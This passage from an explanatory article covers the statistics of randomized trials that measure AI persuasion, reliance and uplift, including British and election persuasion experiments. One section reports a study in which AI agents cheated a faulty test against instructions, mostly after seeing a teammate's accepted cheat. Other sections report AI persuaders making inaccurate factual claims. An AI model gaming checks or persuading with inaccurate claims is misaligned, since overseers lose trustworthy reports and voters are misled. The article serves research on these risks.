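# Why trials of AI persuasion and of other AI effects on people find small effects that need statistics

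## What a trial on people measures and what counts as a small effect

Researchers often run randomized trials to measure how an AI system affects people. They randomly assign volunteers either to use the AI or to do something else, measure the same outcome in everyone, and compare the groups' averages. The difference between the averages is usually modest, while people within each group vary a great deal, so researchers need statistics to distinguish an effect of the AI from chance.

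The trials fall into three types. Persuasion trials measure whether a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions or actions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry behind them, that access to the best systems could come to decide elections, lobbying fights and fundraising drives. Trials of reliance and well-being follow people who rely on AI for answers or company, because they may accept its mistakes, let their own skills lapse or grow lonelier. Uplift trials measure how much better people perform a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear behind these trials, that a model will let malicious users do harm they could not do with search engines and ordinary software.

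### An invented trial

Suppose researchers recruit 400 adults to test whether an AI can persuade people to support a proposed tax on sugary drinks. A computer randomly assigns them to two groups of 200. The persuasion group chats with an AI instructed to argue for the tax, and the comparison group chats with an AI about gardening. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100. The comparison group averages 50 and the persuasion group averages 55.

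The treatment effect is the average outcome with the AI minus the average outcome in the comparison group, so here it is 5 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, defined persuasion in the same way in experiments with 76,977 British adults: average opinion after a persuasive conversation, minus average opinion in a group that had no such conversation. (Papers tend to write "percentage points" both for units on a 0 to 100 scale and for differences between two shares. They are different things, and a reader has to check which one is meant.)

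Random assignment justifies the subtraction. The two arms may differ in age, politics or stubbornness, but only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large chance differences tend to be. Researchers can attribute any gap beyond that to the conversation, as long as participants stick to their assignment and do not influence one another.

Now the people. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical distance of one person's rating from the group's average, and in this trial it is 25 points in each arm. Ratings of 25 and 75 are therefore unremarkable in a group that averages 50. Dividing the treatment effect by the SD gives the standardized effect, d:

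$$d = 5/25 = 0.2$$

With a d of 0.2, the two groups are so alike that you couldn't reliably tell from one of these 400 people's ratings whether that person had heard the case for the tax. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the two distributions share an area of $2\Phi(-|d|/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes in skewed psychological data, gives this formula, which comes to 92% for a d of 0.2. If one person is picked at random from each arm, the one who talked to the persuader gives the higher rating about 56% of the time, against 50% if the AI did nothing. Even with a d of 0.5, the overlap is 80% and the person from the persuader's arm gives the higher rating 64% of the time, according to *Investigative Interviewing Research*, a methods paper on studies of lying. Real ratings pile up at the midpoint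 and the ends of the scale, so the bell curve is only an approximation.

So is the 5-point gap real? The standard error answers a narrower question: how far would the measured difference typically stray from the true effect if researchers repeated the trial with fresh participants? It depends on the SD and on the number of people in each arm:

$$25 \times \sqrt{1/200 + 1/200} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

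The measured effect is thus two standard errors from zero. If the AI had no effect, about 4.6% of such trials would still show a gap of 5 points or more in either direction. That proportion is the p-value, 0.046. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one narrowly qualifies.

The 4.6% is calculated by assuming that the AI has no effect, so it can't be the probability that this assumption is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that the p-value also depends on every other assumption behind the calculation, including that nobody chose this analysis from several because its p-value was low. Misinterpretation is common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55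 studies of how more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals interpret these statistics, and found persistent errors in every group, including statisticians and methodology teachers.

A confidence interval is more useful. It is the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%, given the assumptions of the analysis. Here it runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.1 to 9.9 points. The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true effect over many valid trials, not the probability that this one does. The lower end of this interval is close to zero, and the upper end is a little above 9.4 points, the average effect of the AI conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025. After 400 conversations, the researchers still cannot tell whether the AI has almost no effect or a fairly typical one.

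Statistical power is the chance that a trial of a given size detects an effect of a given size if it exists. Detecting an effect normally means getting a p below 0.05. If the true effect is exactly 5 points, the invented trial has a power of about 52%, so two teams that ran it independently would get opposite results about half the time by chance. Researchers often aim for 80%. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95% in trials of dangerous capabilities, because missing an effect there is worse than a false alarm. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 specialists about their uplift studies and found that the studies had a median of 110 participants. With 110 people in two equal arms, the invented trial would have a power of about 18%, well below both targets.

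Adding participants shrinks the standard error (quadrupling their number halves it) but doesn't change the SD. With 20,000 people per arm, the standard error would fall to 0.25 points, leaving little doubt that the effect was real, but the two groups would still overlap by 92%.

### Who moved

An average shift of five points can mean that everyone moved five points, or that one person in ten moved fifty and the rest did not move. It can also mean that 30% of people moved 30 points toward supporting the tax, 20% moved 20 points toward opposing it, and the rest did not move.

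In *Causal quartets*, Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) drew sets of graphs to show that different patterns of individual effects can produce the same average effect. One of their examples comes from a doctor who was planning a trial of a drug for high-risk coronavirus patients and expected it to raise survival by 25 percentage points. Each patient either lives or dies, so the 25 points is an average across patients. Among 1,000 patients, perhaps 300 would live and 450 would die with or without the drug, and it would save the other 250. The average would be the same if the drug saved 350 patients and killed 100.

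The trial cannot show which pattern is the true one, even with more data. Each participant has two possible ratings, one after the persuasive chat and one after the chat about gardening, and the effect on that person is the difference between them. Researchers see only one of the two, so *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) treats estimating causal effects as a missing-data problem. Random assignment lets researchers estimate only the average of these differences. Asking people for their views beforehand helps, but it does not reveal the missing rating. Someone who goes from 40 to 60 after the persuasive chat might have gone to 50 after the gardening chat, which would make the effect 10 points rather than 20.

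The spread of ratings can offer a clue. If one person in ten jumped by fifty points regardless of where they started, the SD in the persuasion arm would rise from 25 to about 29. But on a 0 to 100 scale, only people at 50 or below have room for such a jump. If those who jumped started an average of 22.5 points below the mean, the SD would stay at exactly 25, and the two arms would have the same spread under both explanations.

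The difference between these two cases matters to a campaigner. If everyone moves five points, roughly 8% of people cross the midpoint from opposition to support, and all of them end up within five points of it, where a counter-argument could easily push them back. If one in ten people moves fifty points, about 10% cross, and many of them end up well past the midpoint.

Counting the people who changed sides gives slightly more information than comparing averages. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, against 24 to 34% after talking to the various kinds of human persuader. The overall difference between the shares was 16.5 percentage points. So for at least about one opponent in six, whether they ended up supporting the policy depended on whether they talked to an AI or a human. The result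 doesn't show which people these were, and some of them may have needed only a little more persuasion.

Researchers can compare average effects between types of people. In the 2025 experiments the average effect was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who disagreed with the stance at the outset. An average effect therefore depends on both the AI and the mix of people in the trial, and the same AI would appear more persuasive in a trial that recruited only opponents. Such comparisons need many more participants, though. If researchers split the invented trial into two halves, say younger and older people, the standard error of the difference between their effects is 5 points, twice that of the main effect. If the effects in the two halves differ by 2.5 points, half the size of the main effect, the researchers need 16 times as many participants, or 6,400 people, to measure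 that difference as clearly as they measured the main effect. Gelman and colleagues cite the same multiple.

### Three meanings of "small"

A d of 0.2 is conventionally called a small effect. The label comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who compared an effect of this size to the difference in average height between teenage girls a year apart in age. Funder and Ozer (2019) report in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that Cohen offered the labels for lack of anything better and later told friends he regretted them. Funder and Ozer argue that "small" is meaningless unless one specifies "compared to what" or "for what purpose".

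Cohen's sense of "small" compares the effect with the spread between people. This helps in planning a trial, because it determines how hard the effect is to see. It also depends on who takes part, since the spread is smaller in a like-minded group. The same 5-point shift in a group with an SD of 10 would give a d of 0.5.

The same effect can look small or large depending on what it is compared with. David Rand, one of the researchers behind a trial in which more than 2,000 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, told Scientific American that preferences moved by a couple of points on a 0 to 100 scale. Rand called this "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary online workers who tried to persuade strangers by text shifted them by 4.7 points,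 professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. An AI that shifted people by 5 points would do about as well as the ordinary workers and worse than the professionals, but better than an advertisement that shifted them by 1 point. Effects can also be compared with those of medicines. A d of 0.2 is equivalent to a correlation, the other common measure of effect size, of about 0.10. Funder and Ozer give a correlation of 0.11 for antihistamines, which people still buy, against sneezing and a runny nose.

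Judging whether an effect matters also takes evidence about how many people the AI reaches, how long the change lasts and what they do as a result, which neither d nor the p-value provides. Funder and Ozer recount a calculation about aspirin after a heart attack, in which a correlation of only 0.03 meant 85 fewer further attacks among 10,845 people. A 5-point shift on the drinks tax might decide a close referendum if the AI talked to enough voters, or it might change nothing because the shift fades before polling day or no vote is held. Small effects don't always add up, though some writers on effect sizes are too quick to assume they do. Funder and Ozer, who are generally sympathetic to the idea, concede that people get used to a repeated stimulus and that some effects level off or reverse.

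An effect can therefore be small in Cohen's sense and large in the other two. From here on, "small" alone means small relative to the spread between people, whether or not the effect matters.

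## Whether a test on people can give a result that needs no statistics

Tests of AI systems sometimes give differences so large that they need no statistics. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an example from 17 experiments on about 20,000 AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools. Each agent received a programming problem and tests for checking its code. One test was faulty, so correct code always failed it, and the instructions forbade agents to write code merely to get past it. Honest agents submitted correct code that failed the test, or reported the fault. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Of these, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94% when it contained a teammate's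 cheat labeled "accepted".

The standardized effect here is about 4, compared with 0.2 in the invented drinks-tax trial. If the true rates are 94% and 4%, a trial with only five agents in each group would reach statistical significance about 91% of the time. The drinks-tax trial would need roughly 1,100 people in total to reach significance as often.

Vaid's test is a large-effect design, meaning a test built so that its possible outcomes differ too much for chance to be a serious explanation. The opposite outcome was just as clear when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Some experiments on AI agents give less clear results. When Vaid compared two ways of linking agents into networks of 256, cheating reached 34% of agents in one and 26% in the other, and the experiment had little statistical power to detect a difference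 between them.

Four features made the main contrast clear. First, most of the agents were fresh sessions of one OpenAI model, so they did not differ in background or temperament, and Vaid could run as many as the design required. Second, Vaid controlled what the agents saw and could push it to an extreme. When the record contained three accepted cheats, every agent running on the OpenAI model cheated. Third, the baseline was close to zero. Keeping it there took care, because one sentence explaining how submissions gain acceptance led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat without any example to copy. Fourth, the outcome was yes or no. Such an outcome varies most when the rate is 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%, so there was very little noise in the contrast between 4% and 94%.

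### Why the design breaks down with people

Researchers can restart an AI agent but not a person, and Vaid's experiments show how much a restart can matter. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat while solving one problem, 70% cheated on the next one too, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Researchers have no fresh copy of a person who has already heard the case for the drinks tax, so they have to compare different people, whose existing differences make the effect harder to detect.

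Those differences are large. In the drinks-tax trial, where the SD is 25 points, the bell-curve formula shows that the AI would have to shift the average rating by 98 points for the two groups to overlap by only 5%. The scale has 100 points, so the AI would have to turn total opponents into total supporters, and no real sample starts out totally opposed.

The comparison group also does not start from zero, because people in it have search engines, reference works and their own knowledge, and a fair trial lets them use these. Vaccaro and colleagues insist on this for uplift trials, since taking the tools away would lower unassisted performance and make the AI seem more helpful than it is. The tools keep improving. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so any measured benefit depends on which earlier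 technology the researchers chose as the reference.

Most extreme tests on people would be unethical. Researchers can give 84 agents an opportunity to cheat, but they may not try to persuade people to harm themselves or hand them a working recipe for a pathogen. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills, though they concede that results on a proxy do not always predict results on the real task. They suggest accepting a proxy only if, for example, it predicts results on related tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. That threshold still allows about three quarters of the variation to go unexplained, so even a dramatic result on the proxy could leave doubt about the dangerous task. The participants are proxies too, because researchers cannot recruit a sample of bioterrorists and instead use students or professionals, whose motives are quite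 different.

Trials expose people to AI for a short time compared with real use. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) mostly studied conversations in which an AI persuader had four turns and the participant had at most ten minutes. One of the specialists in Paskov and colleagues' study expected complete novices to show little uplift on skilled tasks because they don't yet know how to use the AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. A six-month trial can capture this, but it also gives participants six months to swap tips with the comparison group.

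The harms that people fear most are also rare. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would come to serious harm during a trial without the AI, and ten in 1,000 with it. Even with this alarming tenfold increase, a trial with 110 participants in two equal groups would have a 54% chance of recording no cases.

Even when an AI performs almost perfectly on its own, the outcome also depends on how people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues note in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. In their randomized trial, members of the public used language models to work out which medical conditions fitted a case and what to do about them. Nature Asia reports that these participants identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than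 the comparison group. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and that the model sometimes misled them. Exams don't measure these problems, because exam questions already include the information needed to answer them.

### What researchers run into

Practitioners describe further problems that shrink the effect or make it harder to interpret. Paskov and colleagues, a team led from the research institute RAND, did their 16 interviews in the summer of 2025 and discussed 16 uplift studies. All but one of the studies were randomized trials that compared at least one group with AI to one without. Six concerned biology, and seven tested in some form whether a model could help an attacker. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. The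 interviewees came mostly from universities and independent institutes. Only one came from an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about how developers run their own trials.

A recurring problem was that comparison groups obtained AI anyway, since anyone can open a chatbot. An interviewee contrasted this with a drug trial, in which patients who aren't given the drug probably can't get it. If a fifth of the comparison group uses an equally good AI in the same way as the AI group, a true effect of 5 points shows up as 4, and the trial needs 56% more participants to detect it equally well. Researchers respond by lending out laptops that block AI sites, monitoring use, or offering an amnesty at the end in which participants can admit to breaking the rules. They can then exclude those who admit it, but I expect this would bias many trials, because the people who cheat are unlikely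 to be a random selection of the group.

 Dropping them could bias the comparison that random assignment had made fair.

Models also changed while studies were running. In one cybersecurity study, a commercial model began refusing far more requests. If such a change reaches every participant at the same time, the comparison between groups still holds, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants finish before the change and others start after it, the AI group has in effect received two treatments.

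Participants also varied widely in their skill with AI, which adds to the spread in their results. They always know whether they are talking to an AI, so part of any effect may come from what they expect of it. Drug trials control for this by giving the comparison group a dummy pill, but nobody has a convincing dummy chatbot. Researchers can at least keep the people who score the results from knowing who had AI.

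Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, address many of the same threats in 33 guidelines. They advise researchers to fix the model version and to randomize at the level where influence spreads, which can mean assigning whole classes or teams when members share what they learn. Assigning whole groups protects the comparison but makes the result less precise, because 20 classes of 25 pupils provide less information than 500 pupils assigned individually.

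### Repeated measures, stronger treatments and high-risk groups

Researchers can get a somewhat clearer result by giving each person both conditions, in random order. Suppose everyone in the drinks-tax trial had both conversations, and each person's two ratings correlated at 0.8. A trial of 40 people would then measure the 5-point effect as precisely as a trial of 400 people split into two groups. But only about 62% of the 40 would give the higher rating after the persuasive conversation, so the result would still need statistics.

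The design also assumes that the first condition doesn't affect the results in the second. This assumption fails for persuasion, because people remember the arguments. It is more reasonable for a programmer who does some tasks with AI and others without, if the tasks are equally hard and practice on one doesn't help much with the next.

Developers can also strengthen the treatment by training models to be more persuasive. If a tuned model tripled the drinks-tax effect to 15 points, about 45 people would give as clear a result as 400 did before, but the groups would still overlap by 76%. The trial would also measure what a determined campaign could achieve with the best available tool, rather than what an ordinary chatbot does to its users. That may be the better thing to measure for dangerous capabilities. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift trials to vary the factors most likely to amplify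 harm, such as training for participants, extra software tools and more computing time for the model.

Studying high-risk groups helps most when the outcome is rare. Detecting a doubling of risk from 1 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 47,000 participants for 80% power, while detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 860. But the result applies only to people like those in the trial, and researchers have the least justification for exposing the people most likely to be harmed. The trial still needs a comparison group, because people recruited at their worst moment tend to improve anyway.

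Researchers can't get a large effect by recruiting only people who respond strongly, because nobody knows before a trial how far each person will move. Moore and colleagues asked participants for their opinion after each of the AI's messages, and a clustering algorithm sorted 84 of them into two groups by how their opinions had moved. The 44 people in one group moved by an average of about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and the 40 in the other by about 44. Such an algorithm will divide any sample into as many groups as researchers request. The persuader also argued against each person's initial leaning, so some of the movement may be extreme first answers drifting back toward the middle.

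### Simulated participants and AI judges

A researcher can simulate participants by giving a language model a description of a person and asking how that person would respond, once with the treatment and once without. The researcher can simulate the same person repeatedly, and no one gets hurt. With 100,000 simulated people, chance has almost no effect on the result. But the model may be wrong about how real people behave, and running more simulations doesn't correct that.

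Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) provide the most encouraging evidence in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. They used GPT-4, by now an old model, to simulate 70 survey experiments that had involved 119,330 Americans. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation held for studies that became public only after GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization cannot explain it. But the predicted effects were too large, around twice the real ones according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. Such a model can help researchers choose the more promising of two messages, but it can't show them whether the difference matters.

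Small effects also make it easy to overrate a simulation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalyzed 156 comparisons from the same 70 experiments. They counted a prediction as a match if they could show statistically that it was within 0.20 SD of the human effect. GPT-4 matched 58 times. Always predicting no effect would have matched 72 times, including 42 of GPT-4's 58, because the human effects in those cases were so small. GPT-4 did contribute something, since it matched in 16 cases where predicting no effect failed, and a simulation that ignored the treatment would be expected to produce only 1.6 such matches.

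A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, predicted effects that were too small rather than too large. Shao and colleagues had it simulate published experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. The simulated people changed their beliefs about what others think by 0.065 SD, against 0.351 SD in the human data. Researchers therefore can't correct a simulation just by halving its predictions. To show that a simulation is accurate to within 0.10 SD, they need human data from about 540 people per group, even if the simulation itself contains no noise.

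Realistic simulated answers don't guarantee accurate estimates of a treatment's effect either. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 climate messages. Three small, older models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions fitted to the human data. However, their estimates of the average treatment effects were off by about 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale, roughly twice the regressions' error. An error of that size is about as large as the 9.4-point effect of the persuasive conversations described earlier. The largest errors concerned what people did. The correlation between belief and action was only 0.11 in the human data but 0.39 to 0.75 in the simulations, as though people who believe in a cause generally act on it.

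Simulations can also find effects where people show none. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison with 156 published studies in which models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. They consider simulations useful for exploring ideas but unsuitable for replacing people in a confirmatory trial. A more defensible approach is to compare a model's predictions with real answers from a modest number of people, estimate the model's error, and use that estimate to correct a much larger set of predictions.

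How many participants this saves depends on how well the model predicts differences between individuals. If predicted and real answers have a correlation of r, even unlimited predictions reduce the number of people required by a fraction r² at most. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a large study of "digital twins" (models given detailed information about a particular person), found an average correlation of 0.20, which would save at most 4% of the participants. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average, and that newer models did not reliably reduce the need for human data.

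Some researchers use AI to judge persuasiveness instead, by having it rate messages or play the listener. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that models failed to predict which comments people found most convincing. The models also changed their views more often than people do, in smaller steps. Moore and colleagues found that the ranking of AI persuaders changed with the simulated listener, which makes it hard to tell which persuader is most dangerous. Their improved listener scored 81 out of 100 for resemblance to a human, against 80 for real people and 65 for a plain language model. However, another language model gave those scores, so they can't establish whether AI judges are reliable.

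AI agents are better used in pilots. One specialist in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested sending them through a trial before any people take part, which can expose broken tasks and loopholes at little cost.

### Where people do show large effects

The benefits of many medical treatments were obvious without a randomized trial. *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues, 2007) describes a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother blew into the child's mouth while the other nostril was held shut, and the bead came out. If the bead had been stuck for two hours and came out within ten seconds, the rate of removal was about 1,440 times higher during treatment than before. In an early series of operations for acid reflux, the share of patients with abnormal test results fell from 95% to 5%, almost the same contrast as among Vaid's agents.

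Glasziou and colleagues suggest trusting such evidence when the rate changes more than tenfold and the p-value is below 0.01. The evidence is stronger if the condition was stable beforehand and the change is rapid. Opinions and loneliness are more like their examples of fluctuating conditions, such as depression. The best-known persuasion results are also far below tenfold. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, AI won over only 1.4 to 2 times as many opponents, proportionally, as human persuaders did. Ratios of around 2 misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy until randomized trials corrected the mistake.

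Dramatic results deserve some suspicion, even in medicine. The University of Oxford's *The role of randomised trials in surgery* describes a search for a rule to identify treatments whose early results were large enough to trust. The rule became fully reliable only when the new treatment appeared 20 times better than the old one, and only four trials in the Cochrane database, a major collection of medical evidence, met that threshold. Most of the striking results came from small trials, where flukes are more common.

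The same mistake can occur in uplift trials. Vaccaro and colleagues divide performance with AI by performance without it, and treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the AI has given people an entirely new ability. If nobody in the comparison group succeeded, a single success among 50 people with AI would trigger the warning. With 50 people in each group, five successes with AI and one without make a fivefold uplift, but the p-value is about 0.20.

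Some trials do find large effects in people, including large gains on written biology tests. A hard written test has much of what made Vaid's contrast clear. Unaided scores can be low, each answer is right or wrong, and the AI can supply most of the answer itself. It cannot supply a changed opinion or the manual skill for a laboratory experiment in the same way.

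## The effect to expect from AI conversations about politics

In recent trials, one persuasive AI conversation about politics had an immediate effect of from 1 or 2 points to about 16 on a 0 to 100 scale. The size of the effect depends heavily on the subject of the conversation, the AI's instructions and the researchers' choice of comparison. Most of the effect disappears within months.

### Policy issues in Britain

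The largest body of evidence comes from three British experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In total, 42,357 people took part. The headline figure of 76,977 participants is higher because it counts people once for each experiment they joined.

Participants passed a short writing test, rated their agreement with three statements about a policy from 0 to 100, and explained their view in their own words. Most then chatted with one of 19 AI models, which argued for one of 707 policy positions. Participants needed only two exchanges to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again.

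The average effect was 9.4 points. If opinions had an SD of 25 points, as in the drinks-tax example, d is 0.38, and the ratings of people who talked to the persuader overlap by about 85% with those of people who did not. d would be 0.47 with an SD of 20 and 0.31 with an SD of 30.

The 9.4 figure is an average over many versions of the persuader, from tiny open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Some had helpful instructions, and others had instructions that turned out to be counterproductive. The figure also depends on the choice of policies. For the first set of conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues picked ten policies with moderate public support, so that opinions had room to change.

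The experiments varied the persuader in several ways at once, and each change added a few points at most:

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 6.1 to 6.9 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| Persuasion training, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
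| Instructions to supply facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The figure for computing power comes from a trend line across all the models. Among the commercial models, the trend was only 0.3 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated size differed by 3.5 points, presumably because OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage. So a researcher planning a trial can't predict a new model's persuasiveness from its size.

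The persuasion training that worked used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. In a July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, this method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with that of a much larger commercial model. Training models to imitate the most successful earlier conversations added 0.3 points, which could be due to chance.

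Telling a model to use facts made it more persuasive than telling it to use psychological techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight sets of instructions, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The claims did not have to be true. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But being false does not seem to make claims more persuasive. A model explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instructions increased its share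 of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

A trial has to be large to measure small differences between persuaders, such as the effect of personalization. That effect was 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so it is probably real. With an SD of 25 and a simple comparison of two groups, a trial would need about 106,000 people to have 80% power to detect it. Hackenburg and colleagues needed fewer because they adjusted for each person's opinion before the conversation. If a trial with a few hundred participants finds a large benefit from personalization, the result is probably due to chance, or the trial tested something quite different.

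Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what the best combination of model, training, instructions and personal information could achieve. A machine-learning model used only these settings to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive. The measured effect in those conversations averaged 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The prediction for each conversation came from a model fitted to other conversations, so a conversation's own result could not affect whether it was selected. However, nobody has tested a single best combination in a new trial, and about 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate. Even 15.9 points is a d of only 0.64 if the SD is 25.

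### Candidates in three elections

Opinions about candidates can be much harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes trials run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. An AI argued for one of the two leading candidates, and participants rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100.

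These trials had no comparison group without persuasion. The treatment effect is the gap between people who talked to an AI backing one candidate and people who talked to an AI backing the other:

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (points) | Gap in intended votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
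| Poland, 2025, first round | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The Canadian and Polish gaps are for the AI with the standard instructions, which about half of the Canadians and a quarter of the Poles talked to.

Because the two AIs argued for opposing candidates, the gap between their groups is roughly twice the effect of either AI alone. In Canada, preferences moved 4.6 points toward Mark Carney after a conversation with his AI advocate and 5.2 points toward Pierre Poilievre after a conversation with the opposing one. Both Polish shifts were 5.2 points. If the two American AIs were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the paper in *Nature*, overlooks this when it describes the American result as a rise of 2 to 3 points in support for the candidate the AI favored.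 The American 2.9 has to be halved before it is compared with the British 9.4, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured the British effect against people who had no persuasive conversation.

The share of people who changed sides also depends on who is counted. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, a New York Times story, reported that roughly 1 in 10 voters in Canada and Poland, and 1 in 25 in the US, switched to the candidate the AI supported. Judging by the figures in the paper's supplement, these seem to be shares of the people who did not already support that candidate. After conversations with the pro-Harris AI, the share of participants intending to vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points. About half of the participants were not already Harris voters, and the rise equals about 1 in 24 of them. The same calculation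 for Carney, with a rise of 5.0 percentage points, gives about 1 in 10. As a share of all participants, the net gain was about 1 in 50 for Harris, 1 in 70 for Donald Trump and 1 in 20 for Carney. A campaign that applied "1 in 25" to a whole electorate would expect about twice as many new Harris voters as the trial found.

The American effect was so small because people already had firm opinions about the candidates. Their preferences before the conversation, together with the AI they talked to, accounted for 94% of the variation in preferences afterwards, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. A referee pointed out in the journal's published peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that Trump in particular inspires strong opinions. An AI that persuades mainly by supplying information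 can tell people little that is new when they have been hearing about both candidates for years.

A fourth trial supports this explanation. Lin and colleagues also had an AI argue for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, the gap between the two sides was 22.7 points, nearly eight times the gap in the presidential trial. So Americans are not especially hard to persuade in general. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the people with the strongest views, and the three election trials differed in timing and AI models. I consider the explanation likely but not established.

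Information mattered in these trials as well. Lin and colleagues told some of the AIs to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument. With those AIs, the gap was 4.2 points instead of 10.0 in Canada, and 2.2 instead of 9.9 in Poland. This comparison was randomized, unlike a count of claims in finished conversations, so it is good evidence that arguing from facts caused much of the effect.

In the American trial, Lin and colleagues could detect a very small standardized effect because they had asked for everyone's preference beforehand and adjusted for it. Participants clustered toward the two ends of the scale, and the paper's regression tables imply an SD of about 42 points, so the gap of 2.9 points is a d of about 0.07. If they had compared only final ratings, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points and the result would not have been significant. With the adjustment, the standard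 error was 0.44 points, and the gap was more than six standard errors from zero.

### Competing against expert persuaders

An AI that shifts opinions by 9 points could be more or less persuasive than a person. To compare the two, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI models against several kinds of human persuader in their 2026 experiments, and made a considerable effort to give the humans a good chance.

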